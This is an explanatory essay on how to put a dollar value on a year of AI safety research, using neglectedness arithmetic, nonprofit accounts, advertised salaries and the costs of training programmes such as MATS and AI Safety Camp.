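# Putting a dollar value on an AI safety researcher's time

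## What is being priced, and in what units

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Donors and people choosing careers often ask how big the field is, because effort probably goes further in a small field than in a crowded one. The field's size can be measured in money (grants, company budgets, computing time) or in people, and writers tend to report whichever they can find. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A headcount like this can't be added directly to a grant budget, because the two are in different units.

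To add researchers' time to other spending, we have to put a dollar value on a year of a researcher's work. Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers and a non-staff budget of $200 million a year. At $200,000 per researcher, the total is $400 million. At $2 million per researcher, it is $2.2 billion, which makes the field look five and a half times as crowded with the same number of researchers. Either price could be correct, because "what is a researcher worth?" can mean several different questions.

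### Why neglectedness needs a single total

Neglectedness, in plain words, is how few resources already go to a problem. It matters because of diminishing returns: people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money and later workers get what remains. The funder Coefficient Giving first created the usual method for building this into a calculation, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantified version. (80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers.)

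What a donor or a job-seeker ultimately wants to know is how much good one more unit of resources would do, where the unit may be a dollar or a year of labour. That is hard to guess directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources. Neglectedness enters as the proportional increase that one extra unit brings, which is 1 divided by the resources already there. Multiplied together:

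good done per extra unit = scale × solvability ÷ resources already committed

Suppose solving a problem would do 1,000 points of good, and doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it. If the problem already receives $100 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and buys roughly one point. At $1 billion a year, the same $1 million buys roughly a tenth of a point.

These figures are rough because solvability is defined for a whole doubling of resources, while the extra unit is tiny. Under diminishing returns, the first part of a doubling does more good than the last. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling solves the same additional amount. In that case, the good done by a very small extra unit is scale × solvability ÷ (resources × ln 2), about 1.44 times the simple product. This correction is the same for every problem, so it cancels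 out when comparing them.

The price of a researcher sits inside "resources already committed". Call the money M, the number of researcher-years N, and the exchange rate v, meaning the number of extra dollars that would do as much good as one extra researcher-year. Then

resources already committed = M + v × N

and v comes in a second time if the extra unit is a person, since an extra researcher-year does v times the good of an extra dollar. A higher v therefore makes the next dollar look less useful and the next researcher look more useful.

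There is some reason to distrust this procedure. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) notes that under suitably idealised definitions the product of the factors is expected value, so the factors are no longer rules of thumb, and that people probably do not apply them this way. Oesterheld also finds three meanings of neglectedness: that more resources would let more promising projects go ahead, that you care about a cause much more than society does, or that few people or dollars are at work on it. People and dollars are comparatively easy to count, but the count is useful only as evidence about the promising projects still undone, and interpreting it requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve. For instance, a field might have ample money and a dozen good projects that no qualified person is free to run. A dollar total would make that field look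 crowded to a donor and, unless v were high, to a researcher too.

### Whose year counts

Pricing a researcher-year requires deciding who counts as a researcher. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) gives a general definition of researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". The manual is the international guide to measuring research and development, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Classification depends on the tasks a person does, so job title, degree, seniority and type of contract are at best hints. A manager who plans the scientific side of the work counts as a researcher, and so, normally, does a doctoral student engaged in research. Technicians, who run experiments or write programs under a researcher's direction, form a separate category. An accountant who works only for one research team is "other supporting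 staff", while a company's general accounting department falls outside research personnel and its cost goes into overheads.

People who count AI safety researchers define "researcher" more loosely. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This excludes topics such as the safety of self-driving cars. McAleese counted anyone doing this work as a researcher, including people working on governance and policy, as well as research engineers and analysts, some of whom the OECD might class as technicians.

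The choice of boundary has large effects. One reader of McAleese's post argued that its estimate of non-technical researchers should be about 55 rather than 93, because several organisations on the list had fewer people focused on AI safety than McAleese had assumed. This would cut the estimate by about 40% without any disagreement about prices. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) again started from a spreadsheet of known organisations, which can easily miss university researchers who do safety work outside them.

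For pricing, a workable compromise is to count as a researcher anyone whose job is to produce new knowledge about reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. This includes research engineers and governance researchers. It excludes office managers and accountants because their pay is already part of the cost of employing a researcher, so counting them as researchers too would count them twice.

An engineer who makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably because customers want it may well contribute to safety without intending to. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by groups consciously focused on the problem. It accounts for indirect effort under solvability, because doubling direct effort will solve less of the problem if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

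The unit of work is the full-time equivalent, or FTE. The OECD defines it as the hours spent on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. A professor who spends 40% of the working year on AI safety counts as 0.4 FTE, and two half-time researchers count as one. Nobody counts as more than one FTE, however long their hours, and totals generally exclude people below 0.1 FTE (about 20 working days a year).

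Headcount, the number of individuals, is never smaller than the full-time-equivalent (FTE) figure and is more prone to double counting. McAleese's first count had a separate entry for people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, until a reader pointed out that most of them were already counted under their employers. McAleese then looked up each poster individually.

An FTE measures how much time someone works, regardless of ability. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, but each still counts as one FTE. A field's spending can also leave out some of its FTEs. The OECD allows statisticians to count volunteers under strict conditions, one being that their research skills match those of employees, and notes that spending figures usually omit them because they are unpaid.

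### Four prices

Four prices for a researcher's year recur in discussions of the field. Employment cost is what the employer pays per FTE per year, including salary, payroll taxes, benefits, office and support staff, but excluding research compute. Replacement cost is what it would take to get equivalent work from someone else, including search, training and failed attempts. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative the researcher gives up, usually a job in industry. Donation value is the amount of donations a leader or funder would give up to have a given person, and surveys of organisation leaders have tried to elicit it.

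Anyone comparing these figures has to check the units first, starting with the period, because people quote a researcher's value per year, per three years or per career. One can annualise a figure (convert it to an equivalent amount per year) by dividing by the number of years if later work is worth as much as work done now. If later work is worth less, one also needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit today. At 10%, three years of work count as 1 + 0.91 + 0.83 = 2.74 years, so $1.5 million for three years comes to about $548,000 a year, compared with $500,000 by plain division. The correction is much larger over a career. Thirty years count as 10.4, so $6 million comes to about $579,000 a year, compared with $200,000 by plain division.

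Average and marginal figures can also differ widely. An average is the total divided by the number of people already there, while a marginal figure is what one more hire or dollar would add. If ten researchers together do work worth $10 million a year, and an eleventh would raise that to $10.3 million, the average is $1 million and the marginal hire is worth $300,000. An organisation's budget divided by its staff is an average cost, and the next employee may cost less because the office and payroll system already exist. The three-factor product concerns one extra unit, which is a reason to prefer marginal prices, though averages are usually easier to get.

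The value of a hire can be stated before or after subtracting salary. When a director says that a hire paid $150,000 a year is worth $500,000 a year, this may mean that the work is worth $500,000, or that it is worth $500,000 more than the salary, in which case the work is worth $650,000. The same ambiguity affects the field's total. Much of the money in a research field goes to researchers' pay, so adding the whole budget to the employment cost of all the staff counts salaries twice.

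The value of a researcher's time also depends on whether it is measured for the employer, the field or the world. When one safety organisation hires a researcher from another, the field gains only if the new job suits that person better. If the researcher comes from an unrelated industry, the field gains a researcher, while the world gains the difference between the value of the new work and that of whatever the person would have done otherwise. Replacement cost also differs between the employer and the field. An employer can replace someone by poaching, which may be cheap, but the field has to bring in somebody new.

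### One researcher at four prices

Mira is an invented researcher who works full-time at a nonprofit safety organisation. The example uses made-up figures and, for simplicity, ignores income tax.

Mira's salary is $140,000, and payroll taxes, benefits, office and support add $60,000, so the employment cost is $200,000 a year. To find someone equally good, the organisation would spend $50,000 on a search and an expected $400,000 on training, because training costs $100,000 per newcomer and only one in four reaches Mira's level. The replacement cost is therefore a one-off $450,000, on top of the successor's salary. An AI company has offered Mira $600,000 a year, so Mira gives up $460,000 a year in pay by staying. The director would turn down up to $3 million in extra donations to keep Mira for three years, assuming Mira's pay is already covered.

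| Price | Question | Figure as first stated | Per year, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment cost | What does the employer pay? | $200,000 a year | $200,000 |
| Replacement cost | What would a substitute take? | $450,000 once, for a successor who stays three years | $150,000, plus $200,000 to employ the successor |
| Opportunity cost | What does Mira give up? | $460,000 a year in pay | $460,000 |
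| Donation value | What would the director trade? | $3 million for three years, beyond Mira's pay | $1 million |

Some of these gaps are easy to explain. The director employs Mira because the work is worth more than $200,000, and Mira accepts lower pay because the job has other attractions. The $460,000 is a loss to Mira and does not measure what charities lose. If Mira had taken the company's offer in order to donate part of the income, which is called earning to give, and had donated $150,000 a year, charities would have lost that $150,000 a year when Mira chose the lower-paid job.

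Replacement cost and donation value look harder to reconcile. If the director could replace Mira with an equal next month for $450,000, giving up $3 million to keep Mira would be a mistake. The larger figure makes sense only if the position would otherwise be empty for most of the three years, say because the newcomers need two years of training and nobody else is available in the meantime. The $450,000 figure assumes that the director can wait for a replacement.

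## Salary and the full cost of employing a researcher

In Mira's invented budget, the employer's costs beyond salary were 43% of salary. Real organisations can spend much more. In 2025, one Californian safety nonprofit spent roughly another dollar for every dollar of research salary, mostly on managers, administrators and the office.

### Building the figure line by line

Payroll taxes and benefits follow each employee. Rent, insurance, accountants, recruiters and managers serve the whole organisation, so each researcher carries a share of them:

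employment cost per researcher = salary + payroll taxes + benefits + (office + support staff + management) ÷ researcher FTEs

Anyone who has only an organisation's totals can work from the top down instead:

employment cost per researcher = (total spending − research compute − grants to others) ÷ researcher FTEs

The full cost per researcher is an organisation's spending, excluding grants and compute, divided by its number of researchers. Support staff are not counted in the divisor because the spending already includes their cost. Grants are excluded because another organisation will spend them, and compute is excluded because it belongs with the field's non-staff spending.

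The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked mainly on technical alignment research until about 2022. It now concentrates on warning the public about superintelligent AI and on governance research, according to a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 split every expense between research, outreach, management and fundraising, so the cost of research staff can be calculated separately. The last share below assumes that management costs are split between research and outreach in proportion to salaries.

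| Research costs at MIRI, 2025 | Amount | Per $100,000 of research salary |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $1,278,362 | $100,000 |
| Payroll taxes | $91,943 | $7,200 |
| Benefits | $137,549 | $10,800 |
| Contractors | $233,104 | $18,200 |
| Travel, conferences and other direct costs | $18,335 | $1,400 |
| Share of management, rent and general costs | $822,025 | $64,300 |
| Total | $2,581,318 | $201,900 |

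The total is a little over twice the salaries, but the ratio depends on some judgement calls. If the contractors were doing research themselves, their fees are not overhead, and leaving those fees out lowers the ratio to 1.84. MIRI also received $243,975 in office-sharing fees, about half its rent bill. Subtracting that as well lowers the ratio to 1.76.

The ratio is lower still for the next hire. If MIRI has a spare desk and its accountant has time, another researcher adds only salary, payroll taxes and benefits, which together come to $1.18 per dollar of salary. A researcher on $200,000 would cost $236,000 at the margin, compared with $404,000 on average.

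MIRI's total spending would be a bad starting point for the top-down calculation because it includes so much outreach. MIRI spent $7.66 million in 2025, the year its leaders published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half of that went on outreach, including $350,208 of advertising. Dividing the whole sum by the number of researchers would count the book campaign as part of the cost of employing them.

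### Dividing a budget by its staff

The top-down formula suits METR better. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests whether frontier AI models could pose serious dangers, and most of its work is research. It spent $8,234,524 in 2024, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR's *Technical Recruiter*, a job advertisement from November 2024, describes a team of about 20 people, so METR spent about $412,000 per person.

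As an estimate of the cost per researcher, $412,000 is too high in one respect, because the $8.2 million includes any METR spending on compute and grants, which ProPublica's figures do not separate. It is too low in other respects, because the filing also lists $457,601 that a related organisation paid to six of the same people, and the 20 staff include managers and administrators as well as researchers. If five of the 20 were support staff and compute cost $1 million, the cost per researcher would be about $513,000, including the related organisation's payments. Both assumptions are guesses, but a range of $400,000 to $550,000 seems fair for METR in 2024.

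The ratio of total spending to salaries varies between organisations and from year to year, so a ratio from one set of accounts may not apply to salaries elsewhere. METR's total spending in 2024 was about twice its salary bill, which is similar to MIRI's figure. But Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, spent 2.5 times its salary bill in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2024, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. The 2022 filing lists a head of operations for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, so some of that year's spending probably paid for other organisations' office space.

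Adding a fixed sum for overhead is usually safer than multiplying salary by a factor, because rent does not go up when a researcher gets a raise. METR's non-salary costs, including compute, were about $208,000 per person in 2024.

### What safety researchers earn

Job advertisements give the most recent evidence on pay. METR (2026) listed a range for its general research job, which had absorbed several separate research postings, and added that it might pay exceptional people "much higher" sums. Advertisements for company safety teams in the United States include Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*; OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and *Researcher, Misalignment Research*; and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*. All three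 companies also offer equity (shares or rights to shares), but none of the postings gives its value.

London has company, government and academic employers of researchers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) advertised a job at the company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its whole pay scale in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research posts that are not specific to safety but give an idea of academic pay.

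| Employer and job | Advertised salary per year | Not included in the salary |
|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | Benefits; no equity |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity, benefits |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | Equity, 15% target bonus, benefits |
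| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | $262,000–$365,000 | Equity, 25% target bonus, benefits |
| Anthropic, alignment science, London | £250,000–£270,000 | Equity, benefits |
| UK AISI, all levels | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension contribution; no equity |
| The Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £45,505–£51,465 | No equity |
| The Alan Turing Institute, senior research associate | £57,000–£58,482 | No equity |

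The top of METR's salary range is slightly above the top of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI labs, and on these figures that is true. But a nonprofit cannot match the companies' equity. Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its pay is well above nonprofit and academic norms but will not match the equity that frontier companies give. The companies' job advertisements don't give a dollar value for equity, so any employment cost estimated from them is a minimum.

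The midpoint of METR's 2026 salary range is about $394,000. Adding the $208,000 of other costs per person from 2024 updates the earlier estimate to roughly $600,000 a year. This figure is for an employer near the top of the nonprofit market and assumes that overheads have not risen since 2024.

Most nonprofit staff have earned less. US nonprofits must report the pay of their officers and highest-paid employees. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* collected these reports from 2019 to 2023 for many AI safety and effective altruism organisations, as part of a review of salaries at MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. The most common pay in 2023 was around $178,000. The data omit many people earning under $100,000, though Kidd thought this made little difference to the yearly medians. Pay for equivalent roles also varied between organisations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR AI, and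 Kidd guessed that this mostly reflected how much funding each had.

Tax filings are also a useful check on advertised salaries, because few people earn the top of an advertised range. In 2024 METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. The best-paid member of its technical staff received $268,462 that year, including the payment from the related organisation. Some METR staff may have joined partway through the year, which would lower their totals, but the midpoint of a range is probably a better guess at typical pay than the top. Redwood paid its chief scientist $314,922 in the same year.

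Each UK AISI salary consists of a civil service base and a technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to AISI's *Careers* page, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. AISI expected to fill the advertised job at level 4, where total pay is £85,000 to £95,000 but the base is £44,195, so the pension contribution is about £12,800. Applying 28.97% to a £90,000 salary would give about £26,100, about twice the real cost.

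Support staff can also be expensive. In July 2026 Resolution was offering $198,000 for general operations work and $346,000 to $930,000 for a security engineer, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* and *Security Engineer, Corporate IT* listings. An organisation that hires at those rates to protect its researchers' work could easily have overheads above MIRI's. Even trainees can be expensive. METR's *Platform Engineer Intern* offered $150 an hour for 16 weeks in autumn 2026, which at 40 hours a week comes to $96,000, or more than $300,000 over a full year.

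### An early price for a MIRI researcher

Estimates were far lower when the field was smaller. The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that compared charities to decide where to donate, built a model that put the cost of a MIRI researcher's whole career at $1 million to $3 million. The model used a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, with a central figure of $1.8 million. That is about its mean if there is a 90% chance that the true cost falls within the range.

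A researcher typically costs more than their salary, because the cost includes administration and office space. This was the reply when a reader of figures like these doubted that AI researchers earned so much. MIRI's 2019 budget put about half its spending into research personnel, so the gap between salary and full cost was already large then.

A career figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the career lasts. Over 30 years, $1.8 million is $60,000 a year without discounting, which would hardly cover a salary in Berkeley. At a 10% discount rate, with the first year undiscounted, it is about $174,000 a year. At METR's estimated cost for 2026, $1.8 million would pay for one researcher for about three years. Using the model's old figure in a current estimate would therefore greatly understate the field's size in dollars.

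### Why estimators use this price

Employment cost is the easiest of the four prices to observe. An auditor has checked MIRI's accounts, METR's filing is a legal document, and advertised salaries are offers that the employer expects to honour. People who disagree about what a researcher costs can look at the same accounts to find out why, but they have no such record to check for a director's opinion of what a hire is worth.

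Valuing researchers' time at their full employment cost also lets an estimator check the total against actual spending. If M is the field's non-staff spending in a year, v is the average employment cost and N is the number of researchers, then the field spent M + v × N that year, with each salary counted once. If this total differs greatly from the figures in grant databases and published accounts, either the headcount or the average cost is wrong.

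Official research statistics use a similar measure. The OECD's manual on measuring research counts what organisations spend on it, and includes payroll taxes, pension contributions and bonuses in labour costs. Using employment cost for AI safety therefore makes the field comparable with others whose spending governments already publish. A donor comparing AI safety with vaccine research, for example, should value scientists in both fields the same way, rather than using salaries for one and what directors would give up to keep their scientists for the other.

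If good candidates are available and an organisation wants to hire them, a funder can use employment cost as a rough estimate of what another researcher-year will cost. The funder can't tell from the accounts whether good candidates are available at that price.

### Where cost is a poor guide to effort

Employment cost measures how much employers spend on researchers, which can differ greatly from how much work those researchers do on AI safety.

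Salaries for AI safety research in London vary widely by employer. Anthropic's advertised salary for alignment research is 2.6 to 3.2 times AISI's salary at level 4. If a researcher moved from AISI to Anthropic and continued the same experiments, the field's resources, measured by salary, would rise by at least £155,000 a year, before equity. Some of this gap may reflect experience, since Anthropic may be hiring more senior people. But even AISI's highest level pays £145,000, little more than half the midpoint of Anthropic's range. The Anthropic researcher earns about five times as much as a research associate at the Turing Institute. The difference in useful work is unlikely to always be that large, and there is no reason to expect it to match the difference in pay.

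Measuring a field by its spending also makes it look more neglected when its staff accept lower pay out of dedication. Suppose two organisations each employ ten equally good researchers. One pays each researcher $400,000, and the other pays $200,000 because its staff care about the work and are willing to live on less. Leaving overheads aside, the first adds $4 million to the field's total and the second adds $2 million. Judged by spending, a field full of people like the second group would look half as crowded, even though they had tried just as many good ideas. Unpaid volunteers are the extreme case, since they add nothing to the total.

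For a donor, the low figure is the correct cost of the next researcher, provided more people are willing to work for $200,000, because a donation to the second organisation then buys more research. But the neglectedness formula uses the same v to estimate how much work is already under way, and a lower cost per researcher doesn't mean that there is less of it.

Salary figures become outdated as pay rises. METR advertised a range of $158,000–$365,000 in 2024. Its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* listed $250,000–$450,000 by December 2025, and the current range is $285,548–$503,116. The midpoint rose by about 51% in two years. The job descriptions changed somewhat, so this is not purely a pay rise, but the bottom of the current range is higher than anything METR paid its technical staff in 2024.

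In the earlier hypothetical field with 1,000 researchers and $200 million of non-staff spending, increasing the cost of a researcher from $300,000 to $450,000 raises the total from $500 million to $650 million. The field then looks 30% larger and an extra dollar looks 23% less useful, even if the number of experiments hasn't changed.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it encourages grantees to plan for larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for talent. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026.

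Pay can explain only part of that sixfold rise. Even if every cost had gone up by 51%, the commitments would still have grown about fourfold after adjusting for it. The commitments also cover more than a year's spending. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and is roughly tripling its capacity. Higher pay can also improve the quality of the work if it attracts better researchers or stops good ones from leaving. An estimator who wants to track effort over time can hold the price of a researcher at one year's level, as economists do when they adjust spending for inflation, and measure growth by headcount. This removes the effect of pay rises but misses any improvement in quality from the extra pay.

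## The cost of finding and training a replacement

Employment cost undervalues low-paid researchers and volunteers. Replacement cost partly corrects this because it depends on what someone else would charge for the same work. But people use the term in two ways, and the figures are not comparable. Statisticians usually mean the yearly market wage of a substitute. People who run or fund training programmes usually mean the one-off cost of producing a researcher the field would not otherwise have had, which excludes the researcher's yearly salary afterwards.

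### The wage of a substitute

Government statisticians who put a value on volunteer work multiply the hours each volunteer worked by the average wage for that occupation and industry. A lawyer who spends a day filing papers for a charity has done a clerk's work, so they value the day at a clerk's wage. Using the lawyer's usual fee would measure the opportunity cost instead. Some economists reduce the wage if they think volunteers get less done per hour than paid specialists.

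In AI safety, this approach would give equally good researchers the same value, whatever they are paid. If replacing any researcher at the two ten-person organisations in the earlier example took a $400,000 salary, each organisation would add $4 million to the field's total, even though one pays its researchers $200,000. A volunteer who did the same work full-time would also count for $400,000.

The replacement cost depends on which labour market the substitute comes from, and choosing one is difficult. A substitute for a level 4 researcher at the UK AI Security Institute costs about £90,000 if another civil servant would do, and about £260,000 if the substitute has to come from Anthropic. Statisticians conventionally match the industry, which gives the lower figure. But this values government researchers by what governments pay, so some of the original problem remains.

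Using a market wage also assumes that suitable people are available to hire. A charity can probably find another clerk within weeks. But if no suitable researcher is looking for work, somebody has to train one, and the wage doesn't include the cost of that training.

### From applicant to researcher

A training programme has to attract applicants, choose among them, and teach and supervise the people it accepts. Some of those people then go into other careers. Others would have become safety researchers without the programme, so the field has not gained anyone. The cost of each researcher it has gained is

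cost per additional researcher = programme cost ÷ (participants × share who become researchers × share who would not have done so anyway)

and spreading that over the person's time in the field gives a yearly price:

replacement cost per year = employment cost + cost per additional researcher ÷ expected years in the field

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, is a cheap example. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, looked up 101 participants from three camps. Since their camp, 21 of them had published their first work on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the participants, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp, and Arb settled on an estimate of 5–10%.

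A camp for 100 people cost $60,000 to $300,000, or between $6,000 and $60,000 for each additional researcher. The true cost could easily be higher. Only 24 people answered Arb's survey, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If nobody who skipped the survey changed career because of the camp, only 1.6% of participants did, and the upper figure rises to $187,500. "Researcher" here also means little more than someone who has published once.

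AI Safety Camp is cheap partly because it pays its organisers little. In a fundraising appeal, it budgeted $30,500 for each of two organisers to run its eleventh edition. Valuing their work at a substitute's wage would raise the estimated cost of each researcher the camp produces.

### What a MATS fellow costs

MATS is larger and much more selective. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme (MATS, 2026). MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and scoring rubrics to help narrow the rest to roughly 600, and mentors ranked the people who applied to work with them. About 120 people received offers. If each application took five hours, applicants spent 11,000 hours in total, or five and a half years of full-time work, which no programme's budget includes.

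Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. According to MATS, the summer programme gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. Subtracting the stipend and computing leaves $13,800 for everything else. For autumn, MATS raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month. Over three months, the stipend and computing would come to $39,000, so $40,800 is probably too low for an autumn fellow unless donated credits cover some of the computing. Without computing, which counts as non-staff spending, the summer figure is $28,800.

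The average cost is harder to work out. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists two gifts from Coefficient Giving in 2025, totalling $15.5 million. MATS was then training about 200 fellows a year, so this is about $77,000 per fellow. Actual spending per fellow may differ, because some of the money may have gone towards the larger programmes of 2026 and MATS has other donors.

The share of fellows who become researchers is less certain than the cost. Kidd reports that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, which may include jobs other than research. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 46% of alumni answered. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. The 78% also includes people doing independent research (29% of respondents), some of whom may have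 had no steady funding. A later survey found higher shares, but MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the results as an upper bound.

The hardest figure to estimate is the share who would not have become researchers anyway. In the earlier survey, 78% of respondents told MATS that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The question was about publications, most commonly posts on the discussion site LessWrong, although the result is sometimes taken as evidence about careers. Someone who would not have written a post without MATS might still have joined the field without it a few months later.

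Some evidence suggests that many fellows were already heading into AI safety. In the same survey, 30% said they would have attended without any stipend. MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might otherwise have done that season. Independent alignment research without a mentor was mentioned by 24%, the same work with a mentor by 13%, and a job at a technology company outside alignment by 21%. Scholars could give several answers, so the first two groups may overlap. Those who might have taken technology jobs seem the most likely to be researchers the program added to the field, but even they might have switched to alignment later.

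*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only one had published a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters proposes following up the applicants who only just missed a place, since they are probably about as good as those who only just got one. Most cohorts are too small for this to work well, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

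The table below uses Kidd's figures of $40,800 and 80%, and the assumptions that an additional researcher stays for five years and costs $400,000 a year to employ. That annual cost is roughly what MIRI's accounts implied for someone on a $200,000 salary.

| Share who would not have joined anyway | One-off cost per additional researcher | Per year, over five years | Per year, with employment cost |
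|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $51,000 | $10,200 | $410,200 |
| 50% | $102,000 | $20,400 | $420,400 |
| 25% | $204,000 | $40,800 | $440,800 |
| 10% | $510,000 | $102,000 | $502,000 |

MATS can measure its costs and count its fellows, but the 80% figure comes from incomplete information about alumni. The first column is a guess. The five-year figure is also a guess, because MATS began only in the winter of 2021–22.

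Even so, training adds only about a tenth to the yearly cost of employing a researcher if at least a quarter of the fellows who stay would not have joined anyway. In the bottom row, the result depends more on how long researchers stay, and training adds $255,000 a year if they stay for only two years.

The table also combines a marginal cost with an average success rate. The 121st-best applicant might be less likely to stay in the field than the typical fellow, or might do less valuable work. Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, commented on the audit that the three best participants in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, an added place achieves much less than the average place. But, as Thomas-Walters replied, the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a safety job without help.

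Kidd objected in the same discussion that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and isn't trying to produce only hires that would never have happened otherwise. The formula leaves out speed, but it can easily be included. Suppose everyone who stays in the field would have joined anyway, six months later. Each $51,000 then buys half a researcher-year, so an additional researcher-year costs $102,000 plus pay. If MATS saves them only two months, an additional researcher-year costs $306,000 plus pay.

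Speed does not help if there are too few jobs. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement makes the field bigger only if nobody equally good would have filled the role. When an organisation has one vacancy and ten good applicants, training an eleventh adds nobody to its staff. A programme's selection process might still save the employer some time by identifying strong candidates.

The cost to a donor also depends on who pays the new researcher after training. Arb Research compared the cost of producing a researcher with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid existing researchers roughly $80,000 a year. If a company or government employs the new researcher, a charity gets all the later work for the price of the training. An estimate of the field's total resources should still include the salary.

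### Quality-adjusted research years

Counting additional researchers gives a doctoral student the same weight as a leading professor. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs research and training programmes, instead used the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models hard to fool with misleading inputs.

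Other work counts for more or less. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. The model multiplies these weights by ability, and then by a sum over the person's career:

QARYs per participant = role weight × ability × sum over the career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

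A programme's benefit is the total QARYs with the programme minus the total without it. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of work ahead. Without the programme, their research would have had no relevance to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs at a cost of about $17,000 per QARY.

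The full model gave these results for student programmes, with two ways of funding research directly for comparison:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Doctoral student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
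| Research scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |

The research scientist in the table costs $500,000 for one year. The model assumes that this scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year counts as 84 QARYs, at about $6,000 each. A QARY is therefore a very different unit from an FTE, and applying the $6,000 figure to a count of full-time researchers would make the field look far too small.

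The results also depend heavily on when the work happens. In the model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because people who enter a young field early can influence how it grows. The Center for AI Safety calculated that, at this rate, it takes six years of research done eight years from now to match one year done today. Adjusting for timing, changes in productivity and people leaving AI cut the estimated benefit of undergraduate stipends by a factor of about 50. In the MATS example, the same rate makes five years of work count as 3.36, which raises the annual training cost in the bottom row from $102,000 to about $152,000.

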